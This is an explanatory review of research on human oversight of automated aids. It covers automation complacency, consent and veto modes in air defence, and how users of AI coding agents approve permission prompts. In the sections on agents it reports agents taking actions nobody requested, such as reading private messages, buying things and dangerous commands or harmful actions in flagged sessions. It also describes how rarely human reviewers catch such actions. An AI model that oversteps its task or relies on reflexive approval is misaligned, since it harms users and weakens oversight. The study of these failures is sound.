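How an aid's errors are spread over time can matter as much as their number. The classic evidence comes from *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Students in a flight simulation tracked a target, managed fuel and monitored the engines. An automated system was supposed to detect and correct engine malfunctions, and the students had to step in when it failed.

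For some students, the automation's reliability stayed constant, at either 87.5% or 56.25% of malfunctions handled. For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Students caught 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When engine monitoring was the only task, students detected failures very well whether reliability was constant or varied.

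On these figures, varying reliability was safer overall, as well as better for attention. Averaged over the session, the automation failed on about 28% of malfunctions in both conditions. With constant reliability, students missed about two-thirds of those failures, so roughly 19% of all malfunctions went undetected by both the automation and the student. With varying reliability, roughly 5% went undetected.

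One explanation is that an aid with constant reliability lets the operator form a fixed opinion of it and stop collecting evidence. If the aid is reliable for ten minutes and poor for the next ten, no fixed opinion of it stays accurate for long. The single-task result suggests that the students could see the failures but missed them because they were busy with other tasks, which supports Parasuraman and Manzey's attention model.

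Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the engine gauges to the centre of the screen and still found poor monitoring of automation whose reliability stayed constant. The students had therefore not overlooked failures merely because the gauges were off to one side. But the automation in these experiments failed far more often than any airline would tolerate, and nobody would periodically make a real aid less reliable to keep its operator alert. The practical lesson is only that a long, steady record is a reason to expect weak monitoring, even if the record is mediocre.

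An aid's level of reliability also affects complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring people's tendency to become complacent, cites a study in which people detected more failures when an aid was less reliable, but even then detected fewer than people who did the job manually. An operator who knows that an aid is unreliable may therefore still monitor less well than one who has no aid.

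### Very reliable aids

As an aid makes fewer errors, the operator becomes less likely to catch each one. Research cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* suggests that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly when people get no explanation of the system's behaviour. An operator who seldom sees a failure has little reason to keep checking, as in the earlier calculation based on remembered samples.

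Even operators who keep checking a very reliable aid are usually wrong when they disagree with it. Suppose the aid is right in 98% of yes-or-no cases, the operator working alone is right in 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they would disagree 164 times, with the aid right in 147 of those and the operator in 17.

If the operator overrules the aid in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, about 8 or 9 errors disappear and about 73 new ones take their place. Accuracy falls from the aid's 98% to 91.5%, although this is still better than the operator's 85%. To improve on the aid, the operator has to overrule it far more readily when it is wrong than when it is right. If *q* is the aid's error rate and *h* the operator's accuracy, the ratio between the two overruling rates must exceed:

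(1 − *q*)(1 − *h*) / (*qh*)

With the numbers above, the required ratio is about 8.6. The ratio is 0.7 for an aid that is wrong in 20% of cases, so even overruling it at random would help. It is 176 for an aid that is wrong once in 1,000 cases, and hardly anyone can distinguish good advice from bad that well. The ratio can be lower if the aid's errors are obvious to the operator.

In experiments, when a decision aid is more accurate than a person, the two together often do better than the person alone but worse than the aid alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites this finding from *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*, published by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues in an IEEE journal in 2025, and from other papers. The In-Mind article lists examples from medical diagnosis, baggage screening,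 face matching, sports betting and the detection of fake reviews. In one of the medical studies, experienced radiologists detected lung cancer on CT scans with about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the AI system.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, say that people should generally use an alarm system if it discriminates better than they do, even though it makes mistakes, and do the task manually if they discriminate better. Most studies find that people do the task manually more often than they should, so that person and alarm together have lower sensitivity than the alarm alone. One theory is that operators use the system only when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, which leads to disuse if they overrate themselves or underrate the system.

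In-Mind suggests that people interfere with good advice because they need to feel useful, underestimate AI and trust other humans more. The need to feel useful is a plausible motive for someone who is legally responsible for a decision and would otherwise only approve a machine's answer. Greater trust in humans is less convincing as a general explanation, because labeling advice as human did not make it more influential in Gaube and colleagues' experiment with physicians or in the trust game.

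Comparing the accuracy of an operator using the aid with that of the aid alone does not settle whether the operator is worth having. In-Mind argues that the important question has become what happens when the AI is right and the person disagrees. That follows if errors are isolated and equally harmful. But a very reliable aid may also break down for a week after a software update, or fail on every patient scanned with a new machine. An operator who lowers accuracy by a few points in ordinary use might still be worth having if they notice such a run of errors and stop it.

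### Errors that operators can anticipate

An operator is more likely to catch an aid's errors if those errors follow a pattern. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites research in which the benefits of decision support depended on users forming realistic expectations about when the system was likely to err.

Suppose an aid is wrong in 100 of 1,000 scans. If all its errors occur among the 150 scans of children, an operator who knows this can find every error by checking just those 150. If the errors are scattered at random, checking 150 scans will uncover only about 15, and the operator must check all 1,000 to be sure of finding all 100. The aid is 90% accurate in both cases, but finding every error takes nearly seven times as much checking in the second.

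*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examined how an AI system's pattern of errors affects the people who use it. Online workers played a game in which an AI system recommended whether to treat objects on an assembly line as defective, and they chose whether to accept each recommendation. The researchers controlled which objects the system got wrong. Workers and the system did better together when the errors followed a simple rule, such as one based on a couple of visible features, and when the system erred every time the rule applied. When the rule was complicated or held only some of the time, workers had more trouble learning when to override the system.

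The same group also pointed out that an update can make an aid more accurate but less safe to use. If the new version fixes some errors but makes others on cases the old version handled reliably, users will continue to trust it on those cases. A radiologist who has learned to double-check the aid on children's scans will keep doing so after the manufacturer has fixed those errors, and may not check the adult scans where the new errors occur.

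Operators may not have to discover the rule behind a system's errors by themselves. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) found that explaining the system's weaknesses improved joint performance. This can work only if the developers know the weaknesses, which is harder to guarantee when an aid operates in new surroundings.

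Human checking also works much better when a system's errors fall on cases that people find easy, because an operator who looks will see them, than when they fall on cases that people also find hard. In the otitis experiment, participants working alone found the images with wrong suggestions harder than the others, so they were poorly placed to correct the aid. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that human error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of finding them, and whether the overseer has an effective way to intervene.

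Errors on easy cases have two drawbacks, though. People may not check a case that seems too simple for the aid to get wrong. If they do catch such an error, they may lose more trust in the aid than they should. *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, 2006) reports this loss of trust. If an aid reads difficult scans superbly but sometimes misses something obvious, users may therefore ignore it on the difficult scans as well.

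Language models' strengths and weaknesses do not closely match what people find easy or hard. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a model's performance on one question to another. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the questions that people chose to entrust to them. People had seen good answers and expected equally good ones on questions where the model was weak.

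The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the problem lies partly in how people generalise, which better models do not change. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* says that people find it harder to tell accurate from inaccurate output as systems become more advanced, and that the output of generative tools is often persuasive whether or not it is correct. When a prescribing alert names the wrong medicine, the physician has a specific claim to look up, whereas someone reading a fluent paragraph with one wrong sentence has no indication of which sentence to check.

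### An aid that gets worse

An aid's reliability can also decline while people are using it, for instance when patients or equipment change in ways its training data did not cover. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that researchers called for testing people with good, mediocre and poor AI performance before organisations adopt such systems. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, ran a similar test within a single session, using an aid that deteriorated from good to useless.

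The participants were 48 people in Germany, described in the paper as physicians. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians and 11 were more experienced. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds through headphones, with two visual displays of the sound, and classified each recording as normal or abnormal. Half were abnormal.

Participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, with 97% sensitivity and 89% specificity. But the researchers had edited its recommendations to get steadily worse over four blocks of ten recordings. Most of its early errors were false alarms, consistent with the stated figures.

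| Block | AI reliability | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 |

In the advice-first group, 24 participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other 24, the judgement-first group, classified each recording alone, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Their initial answers also showed how well people did without help.

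With the AI, participants classified 81.5% of recordings correctly in the first block, compared with 90% for the AI alone, and 58.3% in the last. Unaided performance did not change significantly over the session. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should beat the AI alone, or they should at least do no worse than the unaided person. Participants did not meet the first standard in the first block, when the AI was good. In the other three blocks, when the AI was bad, they did better than the AI but worse than people without it, so they did not meet the second.

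The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so the 58.3% figure means participants ended up agreeing with a wrong recommendation almost 42% of the time. An operator who had worked out that the AI was always wrong in this block could have scored 100% by reversing every recommendation.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%), three from each group, mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed reduced reliability. Average trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, which is about neutral, although the AI had just been wrong ten times in a row.

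These results look very different from those of Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, whose students did better when the automation's reliability changed. A student who looked at the engine gauges in the flight simulation could see that the automation had failed. A physician who hears a murmur that the AI does not report cannot be sure which of them is wrong, and participants did not learn the right answer after each recording. In the first three blocks, their main clue was how often they disagreed with the AI.

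Disagreement is at first only weak evidence of the AI's errors. For example, if a physician working alone is right 75% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's, the two would disagree on an average of 3 recordings in the first block, 4.5 in the second, 5 in the third and 7.5 in the fourth. Chance could easily hide the early changes, because the number of disagreements in ten recordings commonly varies by one or two. The increase in the last block should have been more noticeable, but a physician who trusts the AI can interpret repeated disagreements as their own mistakes.

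In the judgement-first group, participants' confidence in their initial answers fell over the session, although those answers did not become less accurate. Their confidence also began to fall before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to question their own judgement instead of the AI's. Tiredness or harder-sounding recordings might also have lowered confidence, though a pilot test had aimed to make the blocks equally difficult.

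Making an independent judgement first, a form of cognitive forcing, did not help. In the last block, the advice-first group got 64.6% of recordings right and the judgement-first group 52.1%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The change in performance across the blocks differed significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.037). But the standard deviations imply a standard error of about 7 points for the 12.5-point gap in the last block, so that gap alone could be due to chance. The evidence that judging first had no clear benefit is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

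The last block is also hard to interpret because the researchers paired each recording with the visual display of a different one. They intended this mismatch as another sign of malfunction, but they cannot tell whether it or the AI's errors produced the pattern in that block. The judgement-first group heard and saw the same mismatched material before they received advice, and their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly. The mismatch alone is therefore unlikely to explain the poor final scores, although with 24 people the researchers could have missed a moderate drop. The mismatch could also have made participants less sure of themselves and so more willing to follow the AI.

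Every participant saw the blocks in the same order, so practice and fatigue may have contributed too. Few real aids go from 90% to zero within 40 cases. A smaller decline over several months would presumably be harder to notice, because each physician would see only a few of the extra errors. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between correcting individual outputs as they appear and monitoring combined results over days or weeks. A hospital that compares an aid's outputs with confirmed diagnoses can detect a decline that no single physician would notice.

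### Outcomes that contradict the aid

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians do better when they find out what happened to each patient, in two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians. An AI system had supposedly sorted 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease into 30 who were highly sensitive to a new treatment and 30 who were not very sensitive. Each physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

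The AI's labels did not predict how patients would respond to the treatment, since both groups responded identically. In Experiment 1, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the treatment and 20% without it. In Experiment 2, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. If effectiveness is the difference between the two recovery rates, the correct ratings were 50 in Experiment 1 and 0 in Experiment 2.

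| | Patients treated | Effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Experiment 1, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Experiment 2, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when deciding whom to treat, and still believed them after seeing 60 outcomes. In Experiment 1, their rating for the low-sensitivity group was almost exactly right, which could mean they had learned something from those patients. Experiment 2 makes this doubtful, because the treatment went from very useful to useless and the ratings hardly changed. Physicians may simply have put the low-sensitivity group near the middle of the scale, which was marked "moderately effective", and the other group somewhat higher.

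The wrong labels were hard to detect partly because the physicians' decisions affected the evidence they saw. At the treatment rates in Experiment 1, about 19 of the 30 patients labeled high-sensitivity would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 labeled low-sensitivity, only because more of the first group had received the treatment. A physician who compared total recoveries would conclude that the labels were right. To see the error, the physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, 70% of whom recovered in both.

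In Experiment 2, the physicians needed to compare treated with untreated patients to discover that the treatment did not work. The average physician left only six or seven high-sensitivity patients untreated, which is not many to learn from, but also left 19 low-sensitivity patients untreated. About 13 of those 19 would have recovered, so the evidence was available at least for that group. Physicians who treated more patients tended to rate the useless treatment as more effective, as one would expect if they mainly counted recoveries that followed treatment.

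In Experiment 1, neither the physicians' general attitudes towards AI nor how reliable they thought this AI was made a significant difference to how often they gave the treatment. The effect may not be specific to AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, in an experiment that did not describe the classification as AI-based. Neither of the new experiments included a group of physicians who saw no labels, or one that saw labels from a human expert, so they do not show how much the AI description added to the effect.

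Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and in practice they use classification systems that others have validated. The instructions did not state whether this one had been validated, and a warning that it was experimental might have made them weigh the outcomes more heavily. The participants reported their own profession on a survey platform, and the game's fictitious patients had no medical history that a physician could use to question a label.

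Deference explains the treatment decisions better than it explains the ratings, because the physicians gave the ratings after seeing all the outcomes. To test the labels properly, they would have had to treat more of the low-sensitivity patients and withhold the treatment from more of the others. That would be harmless in a game, but on a ward physicians would have to go against the aid with real patients to find out whether it was wrong.

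## Preset operating modes: approving each action or stopping it

The aids in those experiments gave advice, and nothing happened to a patient until a physician acted. Other systems can themselves fire a missile, change an aircraft's descent or delete a file, so their designers have to decide what the system does if the operator does nothing. In *consent mode*, the system acts only after the operator approves, while in *veto mode* it acts unless the operator stops it.

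### What the operator's silence means

Suppose an air-defence system has classified a radar contact as hostile. In consent mode, the operator sees the contact, the classification and a request to approve firing. The system holds fire if the operator is still studying the screen or has left the room. In veto mode, the operator sees the same contact and a notice that the system is about to fire. It fires unless the operator cancels, so leaving the room has the same effect as approving.

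Consent mode has no built-in deadline for approving an action, though the situation may impose one. For example, approval must come before an incoming missile lands. In veto mode, the designer either sets a countdown or lets the system start at once. If it starts at once, the operator can interrupt only what it has not yet finished.

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer does everything and ignores the person. Consent mode is level 5 and veto mode is level 6.

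| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the operator approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator | The computer has already acted |

A system's level of automation can change in practice even when its settings stay the same. If an operator needs 20 seconds to judge a contact but has only 10 seconds to stop the action, a level 6 system works much like a level 7 one.

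For proposals that the operator never judges, the safer mode depends on how often they are wrong and how much is lost through each kind of error. Suppose a share *b* of these proposals are wrong, carrying out a wrong one loses *L*, and failing to carry out a right one loses *M*. Veto mode carries out every unjudged proposal, so it loses an average of *bL* on each. Consent mode carries out none of them, so it loses an average of (1 − *b*)*M*. Veto mode therefore loses less when *b* is below *M*/(*M* + *L*).

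If letting an enemy missile through is as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, veto mode does less harm as long as fewer than half of the proposals are wrong. If a software agent proposes deleting a folder, a delay may waste one minute, while a wrong deletion may waste a working day of 480 minutes. In that case, consent mode loses less time if more than one proposal in 481 is wrong.

This calculation assumes that operators who have not judged a proposal neither approve nor stop it. But they may approve it without judging it, and then consent mode carries out the same wrong actions as veto mode, with an operator's approval on record for each. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) treats accountability as one of the ethical pitfalls of decision-support systems, with an emphasis on military ones. An approval record can make operators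 look responsible for decisions they had no real chance to assess.

### Pilots who gave consent without seeing the conflict

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well consent mode works with trained operators. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers. Each descent involved a different conflict. In some, the clearance itself contained incompatible requirements, and in others, the flight-deck automation was going to carry out the clearance inappropriately.

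The pilots often failed to detect the conflict and so did not stop the automation, especially when time was short. They did particularly badly on conflicts in how the automation would carry out the clearance. These conflicts are probably harder to check for, because the pilot has to work out what the automation is about to do, whereas incompatible goals can be seen in the clearance itself.

Every descent had something wrong with it, far more often than on ordinary flights, which should have made the pilots more alert. But all the pilots worked in consent mode, so the experiment shows only that consent mode can fail, not whether pilots would have done better or worse with a veto.

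### Two air-defence systems with different presets

The United States military provides a rough, uncontrolled comparison of the two modes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the Army and the Navy govern two similar systems, the Army's ground-based Patriot and the Navy's ship-based AEGIS. Both use radar to track aircraft and missiles and can guide interceptors to them without human input, and their settings correspond closely.

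| Who does what | Patriot | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| The crew identifies each contact | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The system identifies contacts | Automatic identification | Identification doctrine |
| The system selects threats and the crew fires | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine |
| The system fires unless the crew halts it | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine |

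Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement, a veto mode, the default for Patriot. The reasoning concerned ballistic missiles, which leave a crew very little time to decide. That is a fair argument by the calculation above, because a crew that can't decide in time loses whatever the missile hits. The argument is weaker for aircraft, which usually allow more time and are more likely to be friendly.

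The Navy's staffing, doctrine and training favoured human decisions. Several qualified sailors work on identifying a contact, and they can do so by hand even when AEGIS is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty. It sends a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. If no answer came, the manual told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look, or to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short.

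The Navy's procedure also had a default, which determined what the crew assumed if an aircraft did not respond, whereas Patriot's preset determined what the system did if its crew gave no input. Either default could endanger a civilian airliner or a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one, American forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot batteries misclassified and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

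The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Board blamed a series of human and machine failures, none of which explained the incidents alone. It found that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission. It also noted that the Army preferred the automatic mode because it was faster.

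The automatic default does not explain all of the shootdowns, and a consent mode would not have prevented them all. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so the crew already had the safeguard that a change of default would have given them, and a person still confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified contact.

Critics of the Army's air-defence training said it emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot also had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and those habits would have been the same in either mode. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff "is de facto a fully automated system."

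The default may still have mattered indirectly. An Army that officially prefers automatic engagement is likely to train its crews to supervise a machine rather than to identify aircraft, so a crew that switches to semi-automatic mode may have had little practice at identifying them. We can't separate the default's effect from those of training and displays in these incidents, because the same organisation chose all three. The incidents also include no cases in which a crew refused a wrong engagement, so we can't tell how often requiring the crew's consent worked.

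John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, thinks the role left to humans is hard to prepare for and to perform. In an essay published by the think tank CNAS (2017), he argues against the view that newer automation has made the lessons from Patriot obsolete. Better technology produces fewer wrong identifications, but it doesn't by itself prepare a crew to recognise one. Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw (2014) used the Army Research Laboratory's review of the incidents as a case study in myths about automation and warned that the Patriot case was not unique.

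### The Vincennes

The Navy's approach had failed fifteen years earlier. In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew reported it as military and descending, as one would expect in an attack. The aid was right and the crew acted against it, so this was not a commission error.

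Kahn and colleagues present the shootdown as a case of bias against automation, which they link to the Navy's training. That explanation fits only partly, because a person has to notice a reading to distrust it, and the crew apparently did not notice that the aircraft was climbing. Stress and the expectation of an attack could have led even a crew that trusted AEGIS completely to miss this.

Neither consent mode nor veto mode protects against this kind of error, because in both the person makes the final decision. A designer could instead let the system refuse a person's command. Airbus aircraft have hard limits that prevent a pilot from exceeding what the airframe can stand, while Boeing's limits warn the pilot, who can override them. A rule that AEGIS must not fire at anything it classifies as civilian might have saved Flight 655, but it would also leave a ship defenceless against an attacker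 it had wrongly classified as civilian.

The two records show that people can approve an action as uncritically as they let one proceed by staying silent, but they don't show which preset is safer. The Vincennes killed about a hundred times as many people as the Patriot shootdowns, but only because its target was an airliner. Two or three mistakes, with no count of the engagements that crews handled correctly, are far too few to estimate an error rate. The services also had different crews and faced different threats.

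### AI agents that ask permission

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or spending money. Its user is in much the same position as a Patriot crew, but with less at stake and many more decisions to make. Developers offer three main arrangements.

- With *per-action approval*, the agent shows each proposed action and waits for a yes or no. This was the default in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which asked before every file change and every command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains.
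- With a *standing permission*, the user approves a type of action in advance. OpenAI lets users of its coding agent, Codex, approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.
- With *automatic approval*, actions go ahead without the user. In some products nothing reviews them, while in others a second AI model does and blocks those it considers dangerous.

Requiring the user to approve each action is consent mode. A standing permission is level 7 automation for the actions it covers, because the agent acts first and the user finds out afterwards. Automatic approval is a loose form of veto mode, because the user can still interrupt but gets no countdown before the agent acts.

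In consent mode, withholding approval has different consequences for an agent than for an air-defence system. A radar operator who withholds approval may be doing the right thing. When a software developer doesn't answer a prompt, the agent stops and the developer has to wait for the work. The agent's formal default is not to act, but approving is usually the quickest way to continue.

### How often users say yes

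Claude Code users approve almost all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an acceptance rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. The two figures may cover different users or periods, so they don't show that approval rose. In the later article, Anthropic infers that many users click through by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval.

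The contrast with plans shows that users are willing to say no. But a user may reject a sensible plan because they prefer another way of doing the job, and that happens less often with a command to list some files. The 97% figure alone isn't enough to tell whether users approve reflexively. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer with no other objections approves 99.9% of requests, while someone who approves everything approves 100%.

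*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's automatic reviewer using an illustrative 10,000 actions by a coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven, so the user had to answer only three questions.

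That reviewer approves about 99% of requests, more than Claude Code's users do, yet in OpenAI's tests it denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. A reviewer can therefore approve nearly all requests and still catch most harmful actions. To find out whether people catch them too, researchers have to include harmful actions among the requests people review.

### Whether users catch the harmful requests

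In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no professional software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assigned task required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

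The 34 participants who decided on each action separately approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones and spent about eight seconds on each of the 18 decisions. The unrequested action they approved most often, by 30 of the 34, was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. A traveller might well want that call, so approving it is hard to call a mistake. Excluding it, the approval rate for unrequested actions falls to 32%.

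These people were exercising some judgement, since they allowed 94.1% of the required actions. If they treated each kind of request the same way but only one request in 100 went beyond the task, they would approve 93.6% of requests overall, close to the figure for Claude Code. One would therefore expect an approval rate in the nineties from moderately careful people whose agent rarely oversteps.

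Anthropic found much weaker vigilance in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

The testers rejected only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline looks like the growing complacency that Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loop predicts, since nearly every approval had turned out fine.

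Human review by the testers would also have added little safety beyond the automatic reviewer. They caught six (5%) of the 116 commands that the automatic reviewer let through. If their catches had been spread evenly over all the commands, they would have caught about 16 of these. The commands that the automatic reviewer missed were apparently harder for people too.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer with a real project, because they could not lose any work of their own. Anthropic was also testing a feature that it wanted to make the default. Its article does not report how often the testers or the reviewer rejected harmless commands in this experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the harmful ones. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that these problems probably do not explain all of it, but 13.6% is a poor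 estimate of how often a worried professional would notice a harmful command.

Differences between the two experiments may explain their different results. Yan's participants read 18 plain-language descriptions, more than a third of which described something the task did not call for. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many routine ones. The second setup is closer to ordinary use of an agent, where harmful requests are rare and checking seems least worthwhile.

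Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. As graded by a model, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automatic review contained serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have done so according to the task. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk in an average session.

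Users may also review the agent's work and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes defective code that passed the available checks. Participants readily recognised the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they made only generic checks or misread evidence of the defect. One person interviewed before the study tasks said that a long exchange with an agent could consist of little more than "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this."

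A permission prompt for a harmful command resembles a silent defect, since it usually looks the same as the prompts before it.

### How settings change with experience

Users move away from per-action approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Per-action approval was the default at the time, so these users had changed the setting themselves.

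The same users also interrupted the agent more. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), and more experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching for trouble. In this report's terms, users move from consent mode to veto mode.

That interpretation is plausible, but the interruptions are not good evidence that users catch harmful actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users also have more occasions to interrupt an agent that asks for nothing. They often have little time to veto an action, since half of all turns end within about 45 seconds.

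These are also comparisons between newer and older accounts. People who dislike or distrust the agent may stop using it before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group even if nobody changed their mind.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. It analyses 11,429 reviews by 400 people of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Each person had reviewed at least ten submissions. The paper reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined over time. However, the agents may have improved during the same months, in which case some of the extra approvals would have been deserved. Separating the two explanations would require an independent measure of code quality.

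Standing permissions can have a larger effect than any single careless click, because one decision covers every later action of that type. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had written overly permissive rules, and attribute this to frustration with constant prompts.

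A strict default can leave users less protected than a moderate one if it annoys them so much that they switch it off. Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, but did not change defaults that users had pinned. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When users write the rules in advance

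Standing permissions can be strict. A user could decide calmly beforehand that an agent must never delete anything, and then would not have to stay vigilant after 50 approval prompts. Yan tested this approach with a second group of 35 participants, who set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

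Setting rules in advance did not help. The group that did so blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that approved each action separately. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the action came up. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 individually, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

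When a rule produced a prompt for an unrequested action, participants approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the per-action group. Part of that gap may be a selection effect, because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so saw no prompt. But selection can't explain why the rule-writing group had a lower blocking rate overall, because that rate counts the "never" rules as successes. People who have written rules may feel protected by them, but Yan did not test this. Yan also added some participants to the rule-writing group without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

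In a third group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant for approval. If people read prompts more carefully when they get fewer of them, this group should have done better than the per-action group, which faced all 18. Instead, it approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the per-action group's 40.3%. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so removing prompts could still help over a full working day.

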